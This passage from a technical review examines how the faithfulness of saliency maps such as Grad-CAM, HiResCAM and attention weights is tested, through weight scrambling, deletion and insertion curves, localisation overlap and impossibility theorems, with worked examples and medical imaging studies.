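The outcome of a scrambling test depends partly on the pictures. In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a map may highlight it even for an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so it passed this test. The evidence consists of example maps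 for two methods, neither of them Grad-CAM, but it does show that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the model.

A single factor in a method's formula can also decide the result of a test. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the pixel values. After they scrambled a few layers, the maps made without the multiplication looked random, and their SSIM was almost half that of the usual version. The multiplication had copied the photograph into the heat map. With a text classifier, both versions changed when they scrambled the weights.

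Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two deeper faults in the test. The first is that noisy maps score well. SSIM depends on how far two maps vary together, and two patches of random static don't, so a method that drew static would get nearly the best possible score. Plain gradients look rather like static, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps that is unrelated to faithfulness.

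The second fault is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. Cells that were strongly active stay strongly active, and they tend to dominate the random layer that follows. Suppose that one group of cells is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and that both feed into a unit with random weights. Binder and colleagues proved that when the more active group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure after the scrambling.

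In some networks, a faithful map should keep nearly all of its original pattern after one layer is scrambled. ResNets, for example, have shortcuts that carry information around a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained strongly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

They did not test Grad-CAM, but the argument about active cells may help explain its high SSIM scores. If all the scrambled layers are above the feature maps it uses, Grad-CAM adds up the same feature maps with different weights, so places where many of them are strong have a good chance of staying bright.

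Binder and colleagues also compared scrambling with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they replaced the highest-ranked patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in the removal test, but worse than both in the scrambling test. They recommend using scrambling only to detect whether a map responds to the model at all, not to rank the methods whose maps do.

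Passing a test that scrambles a network's weights shows only that the map depends on those weights. The map can still highlight the wrong place, as Grad-CAM did when it highlighted a strip of the image that could not affect a masked network's output. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, provided that the scrambling changed what the network computes and that a correct map would have changed too.

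### Removing what the map highlights

Removal tests more directly apply the intuition that removing an important region should lower the model's score. The best known are the deletion and insertion curves that Petsiuk and colleagues popularised in 2018.

In the deletion test, the tester removes pixels in the map's order of importance, highest first, and records the model's confidence in the class after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. In the insertion test, the tester starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Confidence should then rise quickly, so a large area is better.

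In the four-cell network from the previous section, the score of 7 is the sum of contributions of 0, 0, 1 and 6. HiResCAM ranks the cells by those contributions. Grad-CAM ranks the top left cell first, although it contributes 0, then the bottom right cell, which contributes 6. The other two cells tie, and here the top right goes first. The table shows the score after each removal, which sets a cell to zero. The last column is the average of the four scores divided by 7, a simple version of the area under the curve.

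| Test and map | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, HiResCAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Deletion, Grad-CAM | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Insertion, HiResCAM | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.96 |
| Insertion, Grad-CAM | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 0.68 |

Both tests reveal Grad-CAM's mistake. They agree perfectly, with each pair of areas adding up to 1, because this network just sums its cells.

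When a network has redundant evidence, the deletion test can detect a ranking error that the insertion test misses. Suppose either of two cells, a and b, is enough for a full score of 1, and a third cell, c, has no effect. A map that ranks them a, c, b is wrong because it places c above b. Deleting the cells in that order gives scores of 1, 1, 0, whereas the correct order a, b, c gives 1, 0, 0. Insertion gives the same scores for both orders, because restoring a immediately brings the score to 1.

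The Grad-CAM++ paper used a third measure, the average confidence drop. The tester multiplies the photograph by the heat map, which darkens the regions where the map is dim, and calculates the percentage by which the model's confidence falls. If confidence goes from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%. A rise counts as zero. The final score is the average over many photographs, and a lower score is better.

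A map can easily score well on this measure without explaining anything. One that is equally bright everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect score of zero. According to a survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), Poppi and colleagues made a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM, and it outperformed the leading methods on existing measures.

### Photographs with holes in them

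The main objection to removal tests is that the model's confidence may fall because the hole itself is unlike anything in the training data. Testers have tried to reduce this effect by filling the hole with a blurred copy of the removed region or an average colour, but no fill is neutral, and a blurred boat, for example, may still look like a boat.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain). They removed the highlighted pixels from both the training and test images, trained a new network on the altered training images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, the gaps in the test images were no longer unfamiliar. Several attribution methods did about as well on this test as a random ranking of pixels.

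ROAR takes more computing time because each method and each fraction of removed pixels needs a new network. A more serious problem is that the new network is a different model. For example, a faithful map for the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag highlights the tag. A network retrained without the tags could learn to recognise the horses themselves with little loss of accuracy. ROAR would then give a low score to a map that was right about the original classifier.

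The shape of the gaps can also reveal the label. If a method always highlights the outline of the object, the training images will contain boat-shaped holes, and a network can learn to label those "boat". ROAD, a later method, avoids retraining and fills the gaps with values closer to those in ordinary images.

### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the fill matters. They used 1,022 magnetic resonance scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their classifier was a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice. It was only moderately accurate, classifying 57% of the test scans correctly, although it was better at separating malignant cases from the rest.

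They tested seven kinds of heat map by removing patches in steps of 5%. They tried three fills: a value far darker than anything in the scans, one far brighter, and the lowest intensity in the scan itself. They also tried attention masking, which blocks the chosen patches inside the transformer's attention layers instead of filling them, so that they drop out of the computation. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for a random ranking and three of the seven kinds of heat map, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all the layers with gradients for a class.

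| Method | Dark fill | Lowest intensity | Bright fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The test is nearly useless with the dark fill. All the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random ranking, probably because the very dark patches disrupted the classifier wherever they were. Attention masking separated the methods much better, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled of the four.

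They conclude that rankings depend strongly on the fill, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM took the top two places under every fill, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The order of the lower-ranked methods is less certain, partly because the paper gives two scores, 0.412 and 0.445, for GMAR under attention masking. The fill had its largest effect on how much better than random the good methods appeared to be.

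Grad-CAM's lead over HiResCAM doesn't contradict the previous section, because HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to this transformer.

The study's second warning is about comparing maps for a particular class with maps that are the same for every class. Grad-CAM draws a separate map for each class, such as "malignant", while attention weights give one map for all classes. Under attention masking, where lower scores are better, Grad-CAM appeared to beat the last layer's attention weights, 0.336 to 0.407. Poolpol and colleagues then averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fairer. Its score worsened to 0.475, behind the attention weights and not far from the 0.512 of a random ranking. Nobody uses Grad-CAM in this averaged form, and the researchers do not claim that averaging is the best way to remove the class information. Still, part of Grad-CAM's advantage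 seems to come from its maps being specific to a class.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion don't measure whether a map separates two similar classes. Even a class-specific map can get a good removal score without doing so. For example, a map that covers the whole cat might score well for two breeds without showing why the network chose one over the other.

A map's appearance did not reliably predict its method's score. In a malignant case, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' scores differed widely. In a scan with no lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced visibly different maps, although their overall scores were similar.

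### A ranking that reverses

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) reported a larger reversal in tests of heat maps for networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. The images are small grids showing which chips on a wafer work. Jia and colleagues expected a map to be more faithful if it is computed directly from the operations that a network uses to pass information along. They paired ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, with Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each image patch feeds into the output. They paired Grad-CAM with two convolutional networks and with Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps its features in a spatial grid as a convolutional network does.

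At first the results fitted the hypothesis. Each network was trained three times and tested on 594 images in total, with the removed pixels set to zero. Attention Rollout's deletion score averaged 0.211, while the three Grad-CAM pairings scored between 0.432 and 0.525. ViT-Tiny was nevertheless the least accurate classifier of the four, so a better classifier does not necessarily have a better map. The Grad-CAM maps for one convolutional network had a nearly identical blob in the upper left corner, whatever the defect.

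Jia and colleagues then ran two checks on one trained version of each network. In the first, they applied RISE to all four networks. RISE darkens random parts of an image thousands of times and gives high values to the parts that were visible when the network was confident. In the second, they used the original maps but replaced the removed pixels with a blurred copy instead of zeros. The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better.

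| Network and its map | Own map, zero fill | RISE map, zero fill | Own map, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

With RISE, the large gap between the networks almost disappeared, which suggests that the heat maps, not the networks, had caused it. RISE also beat every other method, but it had a built-in advantage because it finds important pixels by setting parts of the image to zero, and the test removes pixels the same way.

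When the testers changed only what they put in the gaps, from zeros to a blurred fill, ViT-Tiny fell from first place to third and ResNet-18 rose from third to first. Jia and colleagues argue that zero is better for wafers because it is the value of the empty background, whereas blurring a small cluster of faulty chips can leave enough of it for the network to recognise. This reasoning is sensible for wafers, but photographs have no such natural blank value.

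Resolution may also explain part of the original gap. For these images, Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 by 2 cells, too few for a map to show the shape of a scratch, while ViT-Tiny divides the images into 256 patches.

The pattern changed again on a second set of images, photographs of industrial products. Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks it was applied to, with deletion scores of 0.413 to 0.671 against 0.709 to 0.938. This was a smaller study, with one trained version of each network. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies only to the combination of model, method and fill that was tested, and their results support this.

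### Do the tests measure the same thing?

The 2025 survey that describes Fake-CAM found that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank methods differently. Tomsett and colleagues had earlier applied reliability checks from psychological testing and found that measures for heat maps do not all capture the same notion of faithfulness.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains why we should expect this. It compares three measures. Sufficiency keeps only the highlighted features and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Comprehensiveness removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. Infidelity checks whether the numbers in the map predict how much the score changes when the input does. The paper shows that, for each pair of measures, some model has two explanations that the measures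 rank in opposite orders.

On their account, the word "faithful" leaves open which changes to the input count, what response the explanation predicts, and how to combine the results, and the explanation's purpose should settle these choices. A doctor who wants to know whether a lesion was enough to produce a diagnosis needs a measure of sufficiency, while one who wants to know whether the diagnosis depended on the lesion needs a measure of comprehensiveness. This persuasively explains why the measures differ, but it doesn't help with the problem of strange images, which affects all tests that blank out part of the input.

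Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce maps with the best possible insertion curves, and report better faithfulness scores on average than existing methods. But a good result on a test is weaker evidence when the method was optimised for that test. The second network could learn to exploit the model's odd responses to masked images, which would raise the score without making the maps more faithful.

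Møller and colleagues also show that the ranking with the best insertion curve picks out the best set of pixels of every size only if those sets are nested, so that the best pair contains the best single pixel, and so on. Suppose pixel a alone gives a confidence of 0.5, while b or c alone gives 0.2. Together, b and c give 1, but a with either of them gives only 0.6. All three give 1. The order a, b, c has an average confidence of (0.5 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.70, and the order b, c, a has (0.2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.73. The second order scores better, even though it puts a last and a is the most informative pixel on its own. No ranking can start with the best single pixel and also have the best pair as its top two.

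### Similar predictions, different maps

One possible check on a map is to compare it with maps from other models that do the same job equally well. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tried this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using networks that predict how authentic an AI-generated image will seem to people. They kept the weights of six pretrained image networks fixed and trained a small add-on for each to predict the average ratings that 25 people had given to 1,367 images. They did this ten times per network. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.50 to 0.63, while noise in the ratings limits even a perfect model to about 0.82.

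Grad-CAM maps were very similar across the ten versions of each network, with an average correlation of 0.99 for four networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. Some of this similarity is to be expected, because the ten versions shared the same fixed feature maps and differed only in the add-on and the images used to train it.

Maps from different networks agreed much less. Grad-CAM maps were moderately correlated at best. Maps made by covering small patches of the image had correlations near zero on average, except for those from the two VGG networks, which had a correlation of 0.35 with each other. Networks with almost the same accuracy could have quite different maps.

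This doesn't show that any of the maps were unfaithful, because the networks may have used different evidence. The VGG networks apparently did. They predicted authenticity only through general image quality. After the researchers removed the influence of quality ratings, the correlation between these networks' predictions and the authenticity ratings was close to zero. Their Grad-CAM maps also differed from those of the other networks, as faithful maps should. The study does rule out inferring a single explanation from good predictions. You can't tell from a network's accuracy which regions it used, or establish whether its map is right by comparing it with another network's. Researchers have also found that even tiny changes to a single image can alter its heat map without changing the prediction.

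*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit. When two features carry nearly the same information, as boats and water did in the PASCAL photographs, equally good models can rely on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then put the boat first for one and the water first for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the order of the two features open, which makes it incomplete. The paper's examples are decision trees and simple linear models, not heat maps, but the conflict does not depend on the type of model.

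### What a guarantee would need

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that, for a large class of methods, users cannot tell from a feature's attribution how a single model's output would respond to a small change in that feature unless they know more about the model.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete (in a different sense from the one above) if its values for all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus the model's average output over some baseline, such as a black image. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the value it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations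 of the others.

Suppose three models each take a single pixel as input. All three output 0 when the pixel's brightness is 0, the baseline, and 1 when it is 0.5, the actual value. Near 0.5, the first model's output rises with brightness, the second's falls and the third's stays flat. Completeness requires the same attribution, 1 − 0 = 1, for all three, so the user can't tell from it whether making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

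The general result needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart near the input, and that consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this for most questions of interest.

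Now let the user decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", by any rule that looks only at the attributions. Specificity is the probability of accepting "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when "falling" is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show that the networks people actually train are among the bad ones.

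Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem because it is not complete. In the four-cell example, its values add up to 8, but completeness requires 7, because the score is 7 and would be 0 if the feature map were blank. The ReLU also breaks completeness by discarding negative contributions. Without the ReLU, Grad-CAM's values add up correctly at the last layer of a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. The theorem still doesn't apply there, because it requires completeness for every model in the class, and the network is linear from that layer onwards, which violates the second assumption. The fact that the theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM is no reason to trust it.

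Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing one pixel by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. So did plain gradients and two other methods that their theorem does not cover, although these sometimes did much better on tabular data. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM, whose maps are made of blocks much larger than a single pixel.

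Their alternative is to choose a specific question and answer it by running the model many times on altered inputs. One of their examples is whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. If the model's output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with the copyright tag. They used the heat map to decide what to alter, then ran the model on the altered photographs to find out whether it relied on the tag.

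## Does finding the right object show that a map is faithful?

Comparing a heat map with the outline of an object is easier than scrambling a network or removing parts of its input, because it requires no changes to the model or the images, only images in which people have already marked the object. Many papers therefore report how well a map locates the object as evidence that the explanation is good. But a faithful map highlights the object only if the model relied on it, and the overlap can't show whether it did.

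### How testers score a location

The most common score is intersection over union (IoU). The tester picks a threshold, treats every cell above it as highlighted, and divides the number of highlighted cells inside the object by the number of cells that are highlighted, inside the object, or both. Suppose a boat covers 20 cells of a 10 by 10 grid, and the map highlights 30 cells, 15 of them on the boat. The IoU is 15/(20 + 30 − 15), or about 0.43. A perfect match scores 1, and testers commonly count anything above 0.5 as correct.

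The result depends on the threshold. If the tester raises it until only ten cells remain, all of them on the boat, the IoU of the same map rises to 10/20, or 0.5. A threshold can also discard a good deal of heat. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give an example of a map with a value of 1 throughout one object and 0.8 throughout another. If the tester keeps only as many pixels as the first object contains, the IoU is 1 for the first object and 0 for the second, although the second holds 24% of all the heat.

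The pointing game needs no threshold. It counts a hit if the hottest pixel in the map lies inside the object, so a method with 36 hits in 50 images scores 72%. The rest of the map does not affect the score. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) note in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that always pointing at the centre of the image already does well, because the object is often there.

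Some newer studies measure the share of a map's total heat that falls inside the object. If the map's values add up to 50 and those on the boat add up to 20, the boat's heat share is 0.4.

### Finding objects without boxes

Maps that cover objects are useful in practice. Labelling a photograph "boat" is much faster than tracing the boat's outline, and a classifier trained only on whole-image labels still produces heat maps. Researchers use these maps to locate objects (weakly supervised localisation) or to label each pixel (weakly supervised segmentation).

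Raw maps are not very good at locating objects. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports that the highlighted regions often miss part of the object and don't follow its edges. Its method combines gradients and features from every stage of the classifier instead of just the last one. It located objects in ImageNet photographs 4.5% better than LayerCAM, an earlier method designed for that purpose.

This improves segmentation but may make the explanation worse. Classifiers tend to rely on small, distinctive parts of an object. If a network recognises a cat from its face, which takes up 20 of the cat's 100 cells, a perfectly faithful map has an IoU of 0.2 with the cat. Spreading the heat over the body raises the IoU towards 1, but the map then misrepresents what the network used.

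### The less faithful map can overlap better

Draelos and Carin argue that IoU should never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct. A map should be compared with the locations the model used, and nobody can mark those by hand. Scoring the map against the object instead assumes that the model used the object, which is often what the user wants to check. When that assumption is false, as it was for the classifier that recognised boats by the water, a faithful map gets a low score.

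In their modified networks, HiResCAM gives the exact contribution of each cell and Grad-CAM does not, so they knew in advance which map was more faithful. They compared both maps with the outlines of objects in 1,449 PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, choosing the best threshold separately for each method, network and class. The table shows the average IoU as a percentage.

| Class | DenseNet, Grad-CAM | DenseNet, HiResCAM | ResNet, Grad-CAM | ResNet, HiResCAM |
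|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 30.6 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Person | 29.9 | 28.4 | 29.4 | 23.5 |
| Sofa | 32.0 | 26.3 | 36.3 | 28.3 |
| All objects | 29.4 | 28.9 | 31.8 | 29.1 |

Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM overall on both networks. But its lead on the DenseNet was tiny, and HiResCAM did better there on nine of the 20 classes, so I wouldn't conclude that unfaithful maps generally overlap objects better.

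They do show that overlap can't identify the faithful method. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM had its biggest lead in overlap for sofas, where it differed least from the network's calculation, and tied with the other method for aeroplanes, where it differed most.

Human judgement has the same problem. Online workers who compared the two methods' maps more often judged Grad-CAM's to be smoother for all 20 classes, larger for 16, and more focused on the object for 18 (all but buses and potted plants). For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM's focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM's. The workers' impressions also didn't match the measured overlap very well. For aeroplanes, they strongly preferred Grad-CAM's focus, but the two methods had identical IoU.

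Selvaraju and colleagues had expected some conflict of this kind, writing that a more faithful visualisation is typically harder to interpret because a fully faithful one would describe the entire model.

Draelos and Carin suggest that if a method is known to be faithful, its IoU with the object can be used to assess the model instead of the map. They take the low IoU for HiResCAM as a sign that their networks made some use of the background. That inference is weak, because a faithful map of a network that used only the faces of cats would also have a low IoU. The share of heat outside the object would be better evidence of background use.

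### When the evidence is planted

Draelos and Carin also hold that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful. The best reply is that overlap between the map and the object is informative if testers know what the model relies on, which they can arrange by building the images themselves.

Kim and colleagues did so with small black images containing one or more of a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, in random places. They labelled the images by a fixed rule and trained a network until it followed the rule almost perfectly. The rule could be simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present", or complex, such as "answer 1 only if both boxes are present". By generating images that differed in a single object, they could check that the network responded to the intended objects and ignored the others. They then measured the heat share of the relevant objects and counted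 a share above half as a success.

Grad-CAM passed on average under the two simple rules. Under the five complex rules, its heat share fell more than that of the best methods, which only just reached half. All the methods moved some heat onto irrelevant objects, even under the simple rules. With photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method's worst results were well below half.

Under the complex rules, a missing object can decide the answer. If only the large box is present, a network may answer 0 because the small one is missing, and a heat map has no good way to highlight a missing object. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a limit of heat maps in general rather than a fault in one method.

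Arras and colleagues used more realistic images, 10,000 computer-generated scenes that each show three to ten coloured solids on a grey surface. The network had to answer questions about them, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Each of the 39,761 simple questions was about one object, and the network got 98.2% of them right. The table covers only those correct answers. If the object contains n pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the n hottest pixels that lie on it.

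| Method | Heat share | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Grad-CAM did worst, even though the researchers chose the best-performing version of each method and left out images for which Grad-CAM's map was blank. Only 32% of its heat fell on any object. The researchers attribute this to the way Grad-CAM averages gradients. The ranking is nearly the reverse of that in the scrambling tests, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed.

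The network might not have relied on the target object, so Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object. Grad-CAM's heat share was again 0.09. The error is therefore unlikely to come from the network ignoring the object, but the result doesn't show how much comes from averaging. A cell beside the sphere has a receptive field that may include the sphere, so the network could read the colour from that cell. Grad-CAM would then put the heat next to the sphere, while methods that trace the answer back to pixels would put it on the sphere.

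Both studies used networks with several fully connected layers after the convolutions, so their results don't contradict the proof that Grad-CAM is exact at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet.

A test with planted evidence can still mislead if it considers only where the map is hottest. In an exercise from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learns to rely on a marker in a 5 by 5 corner of the image. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell in that corner in 100% of the images with the marker and 92% of those without it. For a map of the plain gradient, the figures were 96% and 56%. The textbook concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector. That may be right if the network uses that corner even when the marker is absent. But a map that peaked in that corner for every image and every network would also score 100% on both sets.

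### Confidence and location in chest X-rays

Saporta and colleagues (2022) ran a large test of how well heat maps locate findings in medical images. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* says they assessed seven widely used methods. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that the test covered ten common findings on chest X-rays and that all seven methods consistently did worse than radiologists. Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other six methods. It fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

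The comparison with radiologists is useful for a doctor who wants to know whether a heat map can locate a lesion, but it is harder to interpret as a test of whether the map is faithful to the network. The radiologists were marking where the disease was, while the networks had learned only to name it. A low overlap score could mean that the network used something other than the lesion, that the method misrepresents the network, or that the map's grid is too coarse.

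Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident. This result supports being more suspicious of a heat map's location when the model is unsure, but it isn't enough to justify weighting heat maps by uncertainty.

Even so, a model's confidence predicts how well its map overlaps with experts' markings only on average. *SHAMSUL* (2023) shows Grad-CAM maps for individual chest X-rays. In two of them, the model gave "support devices", a label for things such as tubes and pacemakers, probabilities of 0.93 and 0.92, but the maps' IoUs with the experts' markings were only 0.18 and 0.06. For lung opacity, the image with the best overlap (0.35) had a probability of only 0.54. These are hand-picked extremes, so they don't contradict the correlation, but they show that confidence can be a poor guide to a single map.

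The correlation gives much weaker support to uncertainty weighting itself, because it compares whole images, while uncertainty weighting favours some regions over others within an image. It also does not show that making a model more confident would improve its maps. A large, obvious lesion is easier to classify and also easier for a coarse map to cover, which could produce the correlation even if confidence had no effect on the map.

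The results of Arras and colleagues fit this explanation. When they kept only answers that the network gave a probability above 0.99999, Grad-CAM's heat share rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. When they kept only objects of at least 1,000 pixels, it rose to 0.29. Size clearly mattered more than confidence, though their network was already very accurate, which may have left little room for confidence to make a difference.

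The correlation also concerns how well a map locates the object, not how faithful it is to the model. The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag could be very confident about a tagged photograph, but a faithful map would highlight the tag and overlap little with the horse.

### Lung scans and the missing measurements

Medical papers still often treat a heat map that highlights the right place as evidence of a good explanation. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap (IoU) of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and the lesions that radiologists marked on 912 images, and a pointing game score of 91%. With the maps, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read the scans about 25% faster. But they saw each scan without the map first, so part of the gain may come from a second look. These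 results don't show what the network used, though they suggest that the maps locate tumours well.

In *Seeing Isn’t Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) set out to test faithfulness directly, training five networks on 1,190 slices of lung scans from 110 patients, labelled normal, benign or malignant. The networks' accuracy ranged from 83% to 89%. The paper doesn't say whether slices from the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets, which would make those figures too high.

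The paper defines three measures: overlap with the tumour, the drop in confidence when the highlighted region is masked, and the similarity of maps from networks trained with different random starting points. It reports no values for any of them. Its evidence about the maps consists of comments on ten example images, only five of them malignant. The conclusions also conflict. According to the abstract, Grad-CAM is much less faithful on the vision transformer, but according to the discussion of the examples, the transformer gives the most precise localisation.

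The overlap measure divides the overlap by the size of the tumour alone, so a map that highlighted the entire scan would get a perfect score. The paper also gives no source for the tumour outlines that the measure requires.

Panboonyuen's reading of the examples shows why location is a poor substitute for a test of faithfulness. The DenseNet maps often highlighted the edges of the scan, and Panboonyuen suggests that the network had learned a shortcut. If so, the maps were faithful and the problem was in the network. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Panboonyuen treats poor localisation as a sign that the maps are unfaithful. Without the masking results, we can't tell which interpretation is right. The warning in the title is reasonable, but this study adds little evidence for it.

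### Moving the heat onto the tumour

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measuring location and faithfulness separately. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 slices from 233 patients and keeping each patient's slices together when they split the data. They then trained a second version with the added goal that its Grad-CAM map should change in the same way as the image when the image is flipped or cropped. Neither version saw the tumour outlines during training.

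| Measure | Ordinary training | With the added goal | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | Higher |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Heat share of the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removal of whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but of the three faithfulness measures, insertion improved, deletion got worse and the third didn't change. The differences in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between the five data splits. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation should not count as better faithfulness. Their results support this, though they come from one dataset and one random seed.

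At the last layer of a standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is already exact for each cell, with or without the added goal. The location scores therefore probably improved because the network now draws more of its positive evidence from cells over the tumour, not because the map became more accurate.

Even after the change, most of the heat lay outside the tumours. The gap between classification accuracy and location scores was widest for pituitary tumours. The network classified them correctly about 94% of the time, but the hottest pixel fell on the tumour in only 13% of images. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other information, including the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The network may be using such cues, or the tumours may be too small for the heat map's coarse grid. Either would produce low location scores, so we can't tell from the scores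 which explanation is right.

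## Do gradient maps or attention weights show what a model attends to?

An attention weight sets how much of a region's content passes to the model's next step, but it doesn't show what that content is or whether it affects the answer. Attention weights can seem a safer explanation than Grad-CAM because the model computes them while producing its answer, whereas Grad-CAM estimates each region's importance afterward.

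### A large weight on an empty region

Suppose a model must decide whether a photograph shows a boat, and divides the photograph into three regions: sky, water and hull. An attention layer then works in four steps.

1. It computes a query from the question, and a key and a value from each region. All of these are lists of numbers. The query and keys determine the weights, and the values carry the content.
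2. It compares the query with each key by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, then divides by the square root of the length of the list. Let these match scores be 2 for the sky, 1 for the water and 0 for the hull.
3. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is e raised to the match score, divided by the sum of these powers for all three regions.
4. The layer multiplies each region's value by its weight and adds up the results.

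If a single linear layer follows the attention step, each region's contribution to the "boat" score is its attention weight times the amount its value would add to the score at a weight of 1.

| | Sky | Water | Hull | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match score | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Attention weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Score its value would add at full weight | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | |
| Contribution to the score | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.21 |

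A heat map of the weights would highlight the sky, which contributes almost nothing to the score. The hull has the smallest weight but contributes about three-quarters of the score.

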